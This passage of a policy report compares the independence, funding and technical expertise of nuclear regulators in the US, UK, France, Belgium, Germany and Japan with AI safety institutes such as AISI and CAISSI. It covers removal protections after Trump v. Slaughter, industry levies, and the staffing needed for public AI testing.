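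Between August and December, however, the NRC had only three commissioners, because the Republican Annie Caputo had resigned too. The NRC needs at least three to act, so any one of them could have blocked a decision by refusing to vote.

Caputo's departure suggests that a dismissal can also affect the people who remain. She cited family reasons, but two people with firsthand knowledge told Camacho she had hinted that she was leaving in protest or before Trump could fire her. They also said she resented not becoming chair. Three people described an earlier White House meeting at which the head of presidential personnel made clear that the Energy Secretary was in charge. These accounts are anonymous and the motives are mixed, but secure tenure is meant to prevent this kind of pressure. A commissioner who expects to lose her post for disagreeing has a reason to comply or leave, and outsiders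 would see no dismissal in either case.

Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, disputes this account. In April he told Congress that the NRC was not under attack (Portuondo 2026, *‘Not under attack’*). In June he said that it agreed with the administration about faster licensing but was not compromising on safety, and that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Seth Cohen, an official at the Department of Energy, had earlier told a meeting to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records that ProPublica reviewed. His remark shows that at least one official expected the commissioners to obey, though it doesn't prove that they did.

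### Trump v. Slaughter

Hanson's dismissal broke the statute as courts then understood it, but the Supreme Court changed that understanding in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. In March 2025 Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC's statute had the same three grounds for removal as the NRC's, and Trump cited none of them. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Court had upheld the FTC provision. The Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overturned the 1935 decision.

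Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion starts from the first words of Article II, which give the executive power to a single president. Roberts reasoned that because presidents need officers to help them carry out the laws, and those officers use the president's power, he must be able to remove the ones he cannot work with. Otherwise voters could not hold him responsible for what they do. Roberts found support in the debates of the First Congress in 1789 and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), which had upheld the dismissal of a postmaster.

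In *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court had avoided this conclusion by treating the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes them to court, and that all of this is executive. He also doubted that independent agencies escape politics, arguing that an agency freed from the president often becomes more obedient to Congress.

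Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal. Since 1887, Congress and presidents of both parties had been creating commissions whose members were protected from dismissal at will, and Congress had given these commissions great power on the understanding that no president would fully control them. She added that presidents already had plenty of influence over them and could dismiss any member who neglected their duties.

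Her most important point about regulator design is that the other rules depend on removal protection. A president who can dismiss members at will does not have to wait for their terms to end. In the example above, the president could empty all five seats on the first day instead of one each June. The party cap would still stop the president from giving more than three seats to allies, but it would not protect the two members from outside the party. After Trump removed the FTC's Democrats, only two members remained, both Republicans.

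The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it refused to let the president remove Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, while her case continued. According to DLA Piper (2026), the majority placed the Federal Reserve among bodies that do not exercise executive power. *Slaughter* describes the possible exception as a tradition going back to the national banks of the early republic. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes *Cook* more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let Cook argue her case.

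The NRC is unlikely to qualify for the same exception. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), by the law professor Jud Mathews, notes that the NRC dates only from 1974 and has no predecessor from the founding era. The importance and technical difficulty of its work make no legal difference. Scott Segal, an energy lawyer at Bracewell (2026), also thinks the NRC performs exactly the functions the Court assigned to the president.

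The Court decided only the FTC's case. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School made this point about the federal electricity and gas regulator in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026), and it applies equally to the NRC. A dismissed commissioner could still sue, but would probably lose.

Mathews concludes that a nuclear accident is now more likely unless others compensate. He bases this forecast on the NRC's heavy workload and the pressure to license quickly, and no accident data supports it yet. He notes that the NRC must still find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" before it licenses a reactor, that a court can overturn a licence that fails this test, and that insurers can raise premiums for careless operators. However, judges know little about reactor engineering and usually act after the decision, whereas a commissioner protected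 from dismissal could have voted against the licence.

### CAISSI's changes of director

The head of the American AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, has had even less job security than the NRC's commissioners. According to ABC News, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted until July, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

A five-year term with removal only for cause would have made the first departure much harder, but it would not have kept Fall from resigning. It also might not have helped with the June order to stop publishing reports, which came while he was in charge. A director with secure tenure can refuse an improper instruction without losing the job, but refusing achieves little if officials above the director can legally withhold the report. Directors therefore need a right to publish reports as well as secure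 tenure.

The NRC also had several heads at once, unlike CAISSI. When Hanson left, four commissioners remained. When a centre loses its only director, somebody from outside has to take over, and an acting head with another large job has little time to run the centre. Five full-time commissioners would be excessive for a centre with a budget of $10 million a year, but a deputy with their own fixed term would give it some continuity.

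*Slaughter* may not prevent Congress from protecting CAISSI's director. The majority accepted that a body which "exercises no part of the executive power" can fall outside the removal rule, and it distinguished enforcement from powers that are merely investigative or informative. CAISSI may be such a body because it cannot order a company to do anything. But it belongs to an executive department, so the argument would be stronger for a testing body that reported to Congress.

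A second argument concerns rank, since the ruling covers the heads of agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court did not directly address "inferior officers", who work under a department head. In two cases almost a century apart, the Court had let Congress restrict the removal of some of these officers. CAISSI's director works below the Commerce Secretary and would probably be an inferior officer, if the post is important enough to count as an office. It is uncertain whether the Court will uphold those earlier decisions.

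Both arguments weaken as the job gains power. If Congress let CAISI block a dangerous model, the director would exercise executive power over private companies, and the president would have a much stronger claim to control the post. American law may therefore let Congress protect an AI adviser from dismissal but not an AI regulator, even though the regulator's decisions would attract more pressure.

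### Promises, party balance and voting rules

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the law professor Sunstein (2026) calls for Congress to create a multimember AI commission but doubts that Congress can still make it independent. He therefore proposes that the president publicly agree to dismiss its members only for cause. He admits that nobody could enforce the agreement but thinks it could still be important.

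Such a promise would make a dismissal more embarrassing, and it might reassure companies that the commission's decisions were not political favours. It would work best with a president who already wanted a credible regulator. Trump dismissed Hanson despite a statute and a 90-year-old precedent against it, so a promise backed by neither would probably not have stopped him. It would not bind the next president either.

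The promise would be more useful if it were specific, such as a commitment to send Congress written reasons 30 days before any dismissal. Congress already requires such notice for inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside departments. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving that notice.

Senators can ask for a promise before they confirm a nominee. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026) lists several attempts to do this for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. In April 2025 Senator Jacky Rosen said she would support a Republican nominee only if the White House committed to the FCC's independence and the Senate voted on a Democratic nominee at the same time.

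The attempts had little success. By November 2026 Anna Gomez was the only Democrat left on the FCC, and a second Democratic seat was empty. On 18 November the committee approved another Republican nominee with no Democrats present, according to *NASA and FCC Nominations Advance Out of Committee Despite Democratic Boycott* (2026). Democrats will have more bargaining power when they take control of the Senate in January 2027.

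The FCC also shows the limits of a party cap after *Slaughter*. A cap restricts how many seats the president's party can hold, but it doesn't require the president to fill the rest. A president can comply by filling three of the five seats with allies and leaving the other two empty.

Congress could close this gap through voting rules, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the options Congress still has. If a five-member commission needed four votes to act and no party could hold more than three seats, every decision would need at least one vote from outside the president's party. A president could dismiss members who disagreed, but the commission could not act again until the Senate confirmed replacements, at least one of them from outside the president's party.

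A four-vote requirement would suit the NRC better than most AI regulators. A reactor can't operate without a licence, so a deadlocked NRC holds up new plants. An AI company can usually release a model without anyone's permission, so a deadlocked AI commission wouldn't stop the release. A president who wanted weak oversight could dismiss enough members to keep the commission short of votes. Requiring four votes only for decisions that loosen oversight, such as withdrawing a safety rule or keeping a test result secret, would be safer. A simple majority could then open an investigation or publish a finding.

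### Tenure outside the federal government

*Slaughter* interprets the powers of the American president, so it does not limit what states can do with their own agencies. A state could give the heads of an AI regulator fixed terms if its constitution allowed this. It could also divide the power to appoint them, as California does for the five-member board of its privacy agency. The governor chooses two members, and the attorney general and the leaders of each house of the legislature choose the other three. Members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, but no single official can dismiss a majority. However, a state body would have only distant ties to the intelligence agencies, and Congress could override state AI laws. Some proposals would instead avoid the ruling by giving the work to private organisations.

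Other countries with nuclear power still give the heads of their nuclear regulators secure tenure. France's nuclear safety authority has five commissioners, who serve six-year terms. The president chooses three, and the heads of the two houses of parliament choose one each. Japan's prime minister needs the consent of both houses of the Diet to appoint the five members of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, and the law allows their dismissal only on stated grounds. Neither country has a rule like the one in *Slaughter*, so either could give the head of an AI body similar protection.

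Britain could protect the director of AISI from dismissal by law, but no statute sets the director's term or limits the reasons for removing them. The director may have ordinary employment rights, but these exist to protect employees from unfair treatment and would not necessarily stop a minister from moving the director to another post after an unwelcome report.

A better British model is the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending and, like AISI, publishes findings but cannot order departments to change course. The Comptroller serves a single ten-year term, and the King can remove them only if both Houses of Parliament ask him to. Ten years would be long for a field that changes as fast as AI, and five might be enough. With a non-renewable term, AISI's director would also not depend on ministers for reappointment. A later Parliament could repeal the protection by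 an ordinary vote, but ministers would have to argue for the change in public and could not simply dismiss the director by email.

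## Who pays for oversight

Even when ministers cannot dismiss a director, whoever controls the money for staff and computers can punish an unwelcome finding. Nuclear regulators get their money mainly from appropriations, which a legislature votes from taxes, and from compulsory fees charged to companies that hold nuclear licences. The fees now pay for most nuclear regulation in the United States and Britain.

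### How nuclear regulators charge the industry

American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover its whole budget from applicants and licence holders, except for the cost of activities that Congress has exempted. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the year's budget at $971.5 million, including $152.6 million for exempt work such as general homeland security and fee relief for nonprofit educational institutions. After small billing adjustments, the NRC has to collect $818.8 million from the industry, or 84% of its budget.

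It does this through two kinds of fee. Companies pay service fees for the hours that staff spend on their own applications or inspections, and these fees should raise $188.2 million. Annual fees raise the other $630.6 million and cover everything else. Each of the 95 operating power reactors owes $5.554 million a year.

The NRC's standard hourly rate for service fees is $337. The agency calculates it by dividing the total of its salaries, support costs and overheads ($788.9 million) by the 2.34 million hours it expects its technical staff to spend on direct work. The rate rose from $318 a year earlier, mainly because the equivalent of about 121 full-time technical staff left, many through the federal government's deferred resignation programme, so the agency had fewer hours over which to spread its overheads. Companies seeking approval for advanced reactors pay only $154 an hour, because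 Congress told the NRC to leave most overheads out of their bills.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies even more on industry funding. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), nuclear companies provided £98.5 million of ONR's £105.5 million income, or 93%. Government grants of £4.6 million paid for work that ONR cannot charge to the industry, such as fire safety and some transport regulation.

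The government grant to the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) came from the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no responsibility for nuclear policy. In July 2026 the government announced that it would transfer sponsorship of ONR to the energy ministry, which wants more nuclear power. This weakens the separation between regulator and promoter, but the effect is limited because ONR is funded mostly by fees, and the energy ministry will supply only about 5% of its budget.

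Fees give the NRC less protection. Congress decides how much the agency may spend, and the fees only determine who bears the cost. The NRC also lost technical staff despite the industry's money. The 2026 fee rule sets fixed caps on service fees for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation, as President Trump's May 2025 order on NRC reform required. The NRC expects the caps to make costs predictable and its work more efficient. But annual fees have to cover whatever service fees do not, so other licence holders would probably pay for any hours above a cap, which would give them their own reason to complain about a slow review.

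### Compulsory fees and chosen assessors

A reactor operator pays fees to the NRC but can't choose another regulator or withhold payment because it dislikes a decision. The NRC also gains nothing financially by pleasing the operator, because the agency's budget for the year is the same whether it grants or refuses a licence. Even a longer review brings in no extra money overall, since higher service fees reduce the amount the NRC must collect in annual fees.

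In the private evaluation of AI models, by contrast, the leading AI companies choose and pay for their own evaluations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, for example, Anthropic formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues believe the voluntary accord between AI companies and the Trump administration endorses this arrangement.

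Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate securities (an "issuer-pays" model), and a bank that did not get a AAA rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities that depended on risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

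The precedent is a strong argument against letting companies pick their assessors, but a weaker one against funding a public regulator through a levy, because a company that receives a bad result cannot take its model to a competing regulator. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, that the outside checker is "neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it". A levy meets this standard only if the state counts as the payer. Counting it that way seems fair when a law fixes the charge and no company can stop it, but not when the regulator has to negotiate its income with the companies each year.

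### What CAISSI and AISI have to spend

Governments fund both the AI Security Institute and CAISI. The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million per financial year, roughly eight times CAISI's $10 million.

The NRC's budget is 97 times CAISSI's, and the annual fees from two American reactors would more than cover CAISSI's allocation. At the NRC's standard hourly rate, that allocation would buy the work of about 20 full-time reviewers. The NRC has much more to do, since it inspects every power reactor and also oversees hospitals and factories that use radioactive materials. AISI is closer to its nuclear counterpart, ONR, with a budget nearly two-thirds of ONR's income.

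AISI also shares a parent department with much larger programmes to promote AI. DSIT says in its annual report that it set up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 with backing of up to £500 million. That sum is not an annual budget, so it is not directly comparable with AISI's funding, but it suggests what AISI would be competing with if the department had to make cuts.

The industry could easily afford to pay for AISI. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. AISI's annual budget is less than 0.02% of that total, though the agreements cover many years.

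OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI, the American institute, more money and support, ABC News reported. OpenAI's backing is useful to CAISI, but the company could change its mind after an unfavourable report on one of its models.

### A levy on six companies

If Parliament raised AISI's £66 million budget equally from six frontier AI companies, each would pay £11 million, or 16.7% of the total. Basing the charge on revenue would reduce what the smaller companies pay but make AISI depend more on the largest. The revenue shares in this table are invented for illustration.

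| Company | Share of combined revenue | Equal levy | Levy by revenue | Levy by revenue if A stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | £11.0m | £26.4m | £0 |
| B | 25% | £11.0m | £16.5m | £27.5m |
| C | 15% | £11.0m | £9.9m | £16.5m |
| D | 10% | £11.0m | £6.6m | £11.0m |
| E | 6% | £11.0m | £4.0m | £6.6m |
| F | 4% | £11.0m | £2.6m | £4.4m |

If company A stopped paying under the revenue-based levy, AISI would lose 40% of its budget. The other five companies would have to pay two-thirds more to make up the difference, and they would probably object. If all six paid equal shares, AISI would lose a sixth of its budget (£11 million), and the other five would have to pay only a fifth more.

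How much a company's threat to stop paying matters depends on how much it pays and how likely it is to stop. Suppose AISI's managers believe that publishing a harsh report would raise the chance of losing company A's money for a year by 25 percentage points. The expected loss is a quarter of A's annual £26.4 million, or £6.6 million, which is a tenth of AISI's budget. If the companies paid equal shares, the expected loss would be £2.75 million, or about 4% of the budget. For a single American reactor, the same calculation gives the NRC an expected loss of $1.4 million, less than 0.2% of its fee income. If that reactor closed for good, the annual fee for each of the other 94 would rise by about $59,000, or 1%.

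The NRC's income is less widely spread than these figures suggest, because some companies own many reactors. Constellation, the largest American operator, runs 21 of them and owes about $117 million in annual fees, 14% of the NRC's fee income. That share is not far below the 16.7% that each AI company would pay under an equal levy.

The bigger difference is that Constellation can't avoid the fee while it runs its reactors, because it needs a licence for each one and can't move them abroad. An AI company could withdraw from Britain, but company A would give up all its British revenue to save £26.4 million, so a threat to leave would not be very credible unless it had other reasons to go. If the payments were voluntary, company A could stop paying and keep its British customers.

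A lawsuit could cost AISI more than a company's departure. If company A won an exemption for itself, AISI would lose £26.4 million a year, but if a court ruled the whole levy unlawful, AISI would lose the full £66 million, even if the smallest company had brought the case. A 5% chance of such a ruling is therefore an expected loss of £3.3 million. Adding more companies to the levy would make AISI less vulnerable to a departure but would not reduce this risk.

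The legal risk is greater in the United States than in Britain, where courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Several proposals would model an American AI regulator on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees brokers. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional. Whether or not courts accept this argument, a company could use it to challenge a similar AI regulator.

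### Independence from the annual budget

The main argument for a levy is that government funding comes from a single payer. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, considers congressional appropriations unstable and prefers to rely on the industry's "deep pockets". In the example above, the largest company provides 40% of AISI's money and would have to leave the country or go to court to stop paying. The government now provides nearly all of AISI's money and could cut it without doing either.

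Kalkar and colleagues add an economic argument for making companies pay for the checks on their own products. Companies profit from these products and know more than anyone else about their risks, but may spend too little on studying or reducing them.

If the levy bypassed the annual budget, however, elected politicians would lose one of their main ways to correct a wasteful or overbearing regulator. Congress keeps this control over the NRC, so charging fees gives the NRC little protection from Congress. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has more freedom because its money comes from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but a year later Congress nearly halved the maximum that the CFPB could draw. A legislature can therefore still cut the funding of a regulator outside the annual budget, but it has to change the law to do so.

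Thomas proposes a compromise in which a law would set minimum and maximum rates for the levy, as percentages of spending on computing power, and a government agency would approve the regulator's budget. The minimum would protect the regulator from hostile cuts, and the maximum would limit its growth. Spending on computing power is growing so fast that even a low rate could soon raise more than a testing body could use, so the law should also include a dollar limit.

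One proposal would collect the regulator's funding from companies that sell computing power instead of from AI developers. The sellers would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer would have much influence over the regulator's income. The benefit would be limited because Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are among the largest sellers, also develop AI models.

Even a compulsory fee can give the industry bargaining power if it has to be renewed. Kalkar and colleagues offer American drug regulation as a model because pharmaceutical companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their drugs since 1992. But Congress has to reauthorise those fees every five years, and before each renewal the regulator negotiates targets for review times with the industry. Companies can use these talks to ask for faster reviews in return for supporting the renewal. An AI levy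 with no expiry date would avoid these renewal negotiations.

### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

Some governments may prefer to license private evaluators instead of building a large public testing body. Kalkar and colleagues call these evaluators independent verification organisations. They look at five existing bodies to see how the evaluators could be paid.

| Existing model | Who pays | Limits as a model for AI |
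|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors | Public companies and broker-dealers, through fees required by law | Needs legislation |
| "Skilled person" reviews for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority | The firm under review | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer, and the review comes after a concern has arisen |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms | Meta, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years | Depends on Meta to top up the trust |
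| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Brands choose whether to join |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and the motor industry jointly | Needs a barrier between funders and the people who review projects |

Their own design is closest to the first model. AI companies would have to pay in advance into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex evaluations. A separate administrator would choose an evaluator for each job and pay it from the fund. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't choose a replacement.

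The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, whatever they found, so they could not earn more by reporting a favourable result or by discovering more failures. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use.

This would solve the credit-rating problem, because an evaluator could not win more work by pleasing the company it assessed. But the fund would still depend on its largest contributors, and the companies would have a strong reason to influence the administrator. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore bar companies and evaluators from governing the fund, and they want a public body to approve its budget and fees.

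Nguyen and colleagues want only non-industry money to fund the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies would instead fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations, although Nguyen and colleagues do not say exactly who would pay them.

They also want companies to make multiyear commitments of both money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. This would make it harder for a company to punish a single bad report. But a company disputing its fees might also cut off access, so the agreement should require payment and access to continue until the dispute is settled.

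Britain could combine several of these ideas. If taxes paid for half of AISI's £66 million budget, including its work on standards, company A's contribution would fall to £13.2 million, or 20% of the budget. A reserve of £26.4 million would cover two years without that payment, enough for a fairly long court case. Building the reserve over five years would add about £5.3 million a year to the industry's £33 million bill. Ministers would still control the tax-funded half, so Parliament would need to fix that amount for several years at a time.

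## Technical support organisations and expert advisory committees

A regulator with a secure budget still needs people who can check what companies tell it, and Japan's NISA had too few before the Fukushima accident. Nuclear regulators get their expertise from their own staff, standing advisory committees of outside experts, and technical support organisations, which are separate bodies that supply analysis and research but do not decide on licences.

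Outside advice can't fully replace a regulator's own staff. The IAEA safety standard GSR Part 1 lets regulators seek advice but holds them responsible for the decisions they base on it. A regulator therefore needs enough specialists on staff to ask good questions and notice when an answer is wrong.

### Support bodies in France, Germany and Belgium

The table compares three European support organisations with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which reviews the work of the NRC's staff in the United States.

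| Body | Who appoints its leaders or members | Who pays | Must the regulator consult it? | Is its advice public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSN, France (until 2025) | The government | Mainly the state, plus a levy on operators | The law named it as the regulator's support, but the regulator chose the questions | Yes, under a 2015 law |
| GRS, Germany | Its owners: the federal government, two states and technical inspection companies | Mainly federal ministries, through contracts | No | Research usually is, contracted advice not always |
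| Bel V, Belgium | The regulator, FANC, which set it up | Operators, through inspection fees | FANC delegates inspections and safety reviews to it | Mostly in major cases |
| ACRS, United States | The NRC's commissioners | The NRC's budget | Yes, on applications to build or run a reactor | Yes, except classified material |

France kept most of its nuclear experts outside the regulator, ASN, in a separate body called IRSN. IRSN had about 1,700 staff, more than three times as many as ASN. In 2024 IRSN delivered 399 pieces of work to ASN, including 179 formal opinions, according to ASNR (2025), the authority that has since replaced both bodies. Because IRSN published its opinions, anyone could compare the experts' advice with the regulator's decision.

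### Support bodies that also work for operators

A country may have only a handful of specialists in a subject such as how reactor vessels become brittle with age, and operators want to hire them as much as the regulator does. A support organisation that works for both the regulator and operators may have to review a method it helped an operator develop. It may also hesitate to criticise a good customer.

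Until 2008, Belgium had a version of this problem because a private association called AVN inspected nuclear plants under contracts with their operators. FANC then created Bel V to take over the work. The operators still pay for the inspections, but they can't choose another inspector. In Germany the risk comes from ownership, because technical inspection companies, which also sell services to industry, hold just under half of GRS.

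The NRC hires Department of Energy national laboratories, some of which also help companies develop reactors. One of these, Idaho National Laboratory, has recommended that Congress stop requiring the ACRS to review every reactor application. This may be good advice, but the laboratory has an interest in faster licensing.

A regulator could refuse to use any organisation that works for operators, but in a small field this might exclude the best experts. A less drastic rule would bar individuals from reviewing anything they had worked on and make the organisation publish its client list.

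### Why Japan and France merged their experts into the regulator

Japan's support organisation, JNES, did safety analysis and some inspections for NISA. The 2012 law that created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) also called for the new regulator to absorb JNES, because it had inherited many general civil servants and needed its own technical staff. The merger took place in March 2014. Two years later, an IAEA review team still advised the NRA to attract more experienced staff and improve its training, so the merger alone had not solved the problem.

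France's reasons were different, since its regulator, ASN, already had a strong reputation and good access to experts. In February 2023 the government announced that it would combine ASN's technical skills with those of IRSN, its technical support organisation. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the government presented the change as a way to strengthen the regulator's independence and resources. The National Assembly rejected the plan that March, but Parliament passed a revised version in April 2024, and it became law on 21 May. The new authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025. It took in "a large part" of IRSN, ASN's chairman told a National Assembly committee.

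Supporters argued that a single body would review applications faster, avoid duplicated work and communicate a single position in an emergency. France was planning at least six large reactors, and the regulator could direct the experts it needed for them. They also pointed out that the American and Japanese regulators employ their own experts.

IRSN's unions and many opposition politicians replied that separation let experts reach a view before anyone considered what acting on it would cost. Inside a single authority, they argued, a manager could ask for changes to an inconvenient opinion before anyone outside saw it. They also feared that a reorganisation would distract staff and drive some away just as the workload was growing. They had some grounds for suspicion, since the law's title, according to ASNR's *On 1st January 2025, the ASN and IRSN became the French Authority*, describes the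 reform as meeting "the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry".

The critics' best argument concerns the publication of expert advice. An in-house expert whose opinion is published in full is more useful to the public than a separate institute that reports in private. ASNR adopted rules on "assessment" and "decision-making" in January 2025, after consulting staff bodies and presenting the drafts to a parliamentary office, according to its *ASN Annual report 2024*. These rules will be tested when the authority's leaders disagree with its experts.

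ASNR's early reports deal mostly with administration. ASN and IRSN had different legal forms and purchasing systems, and France began 2025 on a temporary budget, which made planning harder. ASNR promised to give Parliament, by mid-2025, an estimate of its needs for the next five years. It had a 2025 budget of €380 million, 325 inspectors and 100 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, so research continued after the merger. We can't tell from these figures whether the advice has become more or less cautious.

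### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The ACRS grew out of a committee that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up in 1947. It gained its present powers after a dispute about a reactor in Michigan (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026, *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*). In 1956 the committee told the AEC in a private report that it had too little information to be confident that the reactor could run safely at the proposed site. The AEC still voted three to one to grant a conditional construction permit. It refused to show the report to Michigan's governor and offered it to Congress's atomic energy committee only in confidence.

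In 1957 Congress wrote the ACRS into law, told it to review every application for a commercial reactor and required its reports to be public. The AEC had objected that publicity would make the advisers less candid. The congressional committee's staff thought it unreasonable to assume that experts would change their findings because the public could read them.

Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation*, the NRC's commissioners appoint up to 15 members to the committee for four-year terms. Members work part-time, at most 130 days a year. They read the NRC staff's draft safety evaluation, question the staff and the applicant, and publish a report. If members recommend a change, the staff explain in a published reply what they will do or why they disagree, and the commissioners settle any dispute.

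In 2023 the NRC accepted about 85% of the committee's recommendations in full and the rest in part. This could mean that the committee is influential, or that it mostly recommends what the staff would accept. Individual cases are better evidence of its influence. In 1959 the committee would not endorse a new type of reactor at Piqua, Ohio, without a stronger containment system, and the applicant agreed to add one. NuScale changed its small reactor design in ways that dealt with risks the committee had identified in 2020.

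Critics say the reviews are slow and often repeat the staff's work. *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from Rep. Harshbarger's office, argues that the committee was essential when the government had little expertise of its own, but that the NRC has since acquired plenty. Bowen and colleagues found that past reviews took about 3% to 11% of the time needed to license a new reactor. In 2023, the committee cost $5.4 million and produced 22 reports, at about $245,000 each. That figure excludes the time applicants and NRC staff spent preparing for meetings, which may cost as much again.

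Bowen and two colleagues, including former NRC chairman Richard Meserve, would let the committee skip routine reviews, such as repeat applications for an approved design. They want the committee to decide which reviews to skip, because commissioners under political pressure could otherwise stop sending it difficult cases.

President Trump's May 2025 order on NRC reform told the agency to cut the functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum required by law. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, that minimum is reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards. The order could not remove these duties because Congress had set them out in law in 1957. The committee's membership is less secure because the commissioners choose its members, and the president can now probably dismiss the commissioners.

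### Safety institutes as support organisations without a regulator

The British and American institutes do much the same work as a technical support organisation. They test models, carry out research and leave the decisions to others. The main difference is who uses the results. ASN consulted IRSN because it had to decide whether a reactor could run. When AISI finds a serious flaw in a model before release, its developer usually decides what to do about it.

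Unlike IRSN, AISI can choose its own questions under this arrangement, but nobody has to respond to its findings. If Parliament created an AI regulator, AISI could support it without changing much of its technical work. The law would need to specify when the regulator must consult AISI and whether AISI could publish advice that the regulator had rejected.

The American institute fits the description less well. It has duties to serve as industry's contact in government and to protect American companies from foreign rules. These duties create a conflict of interest much like that of a technical support organisation that has operators among its clients, even though the companies do not pay the institute.

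The European Union has the opposite problem, a regulator with few experts. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. AISI has more than 100 technical staff but cannot impose fines.

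### How many people public AI testing needs

The best-known estimate comes from *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). (The lead author is Merlin Stein of Oxford, not Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute.) The paper compares who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine systems for auditing risky industries. Eight of the systems are American, and one, for large online platforms, is European.

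Public bodies did more of the checking in industries with high "criticality" and in those dominated by a few companies. Criticality combines four factors: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how much it costs to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation had both high criticality and concentrated markets, while private auditors did most of the checking of radio devices and company accounts.

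Advanced AI has few leading developers and uncertain risks, so the paper recommends that public bodies test directly for the most serious dangers, especially where testers need access to a model's internals. Private auditors could check company governance and run standard benchmarks under public supervision. To estimate staffing, the paper scaled the number of public audit staff in each American industry to the size of the US generative AI market, then worth about $25 billion.

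| Audit system | Public audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Securities, radio devices and accounting | 30 or fewer in each | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of public audit staff if AI stays as critical and concentrated as it appeared in 2024. The table shows why they call the figures a first, simplistic estimate. Results for the three most critical systems differ by a factor of 20, and power grid cybersecurity needs more staff after scaling than medical devices do, even though it ranks lower on criticality and concentration.

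Scaling by revenue is the weakest step, because a company that sells ten times as much does not necessarily release ten times as many models. If the market grew to $250 billion, scaling from medical devices would give a staff of 1,000 to 2,000. The number of models and tests would be a better guide. The paper assumes that up to a dozen auditors might be needed to examine a single threat, so teams of twelve for each of six threats would total about 70 people, excluding research and management staff. The study also describes who does audits but does not measure whether they work.

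Staffing has grown unevenly since 2024. AISI had about 30 technical researchers that spring and has since more than tripled that number, which puts it at the bottom of the paper's range. The EU's 36-person unit is well below the range, although its market is much larger than Britain's.

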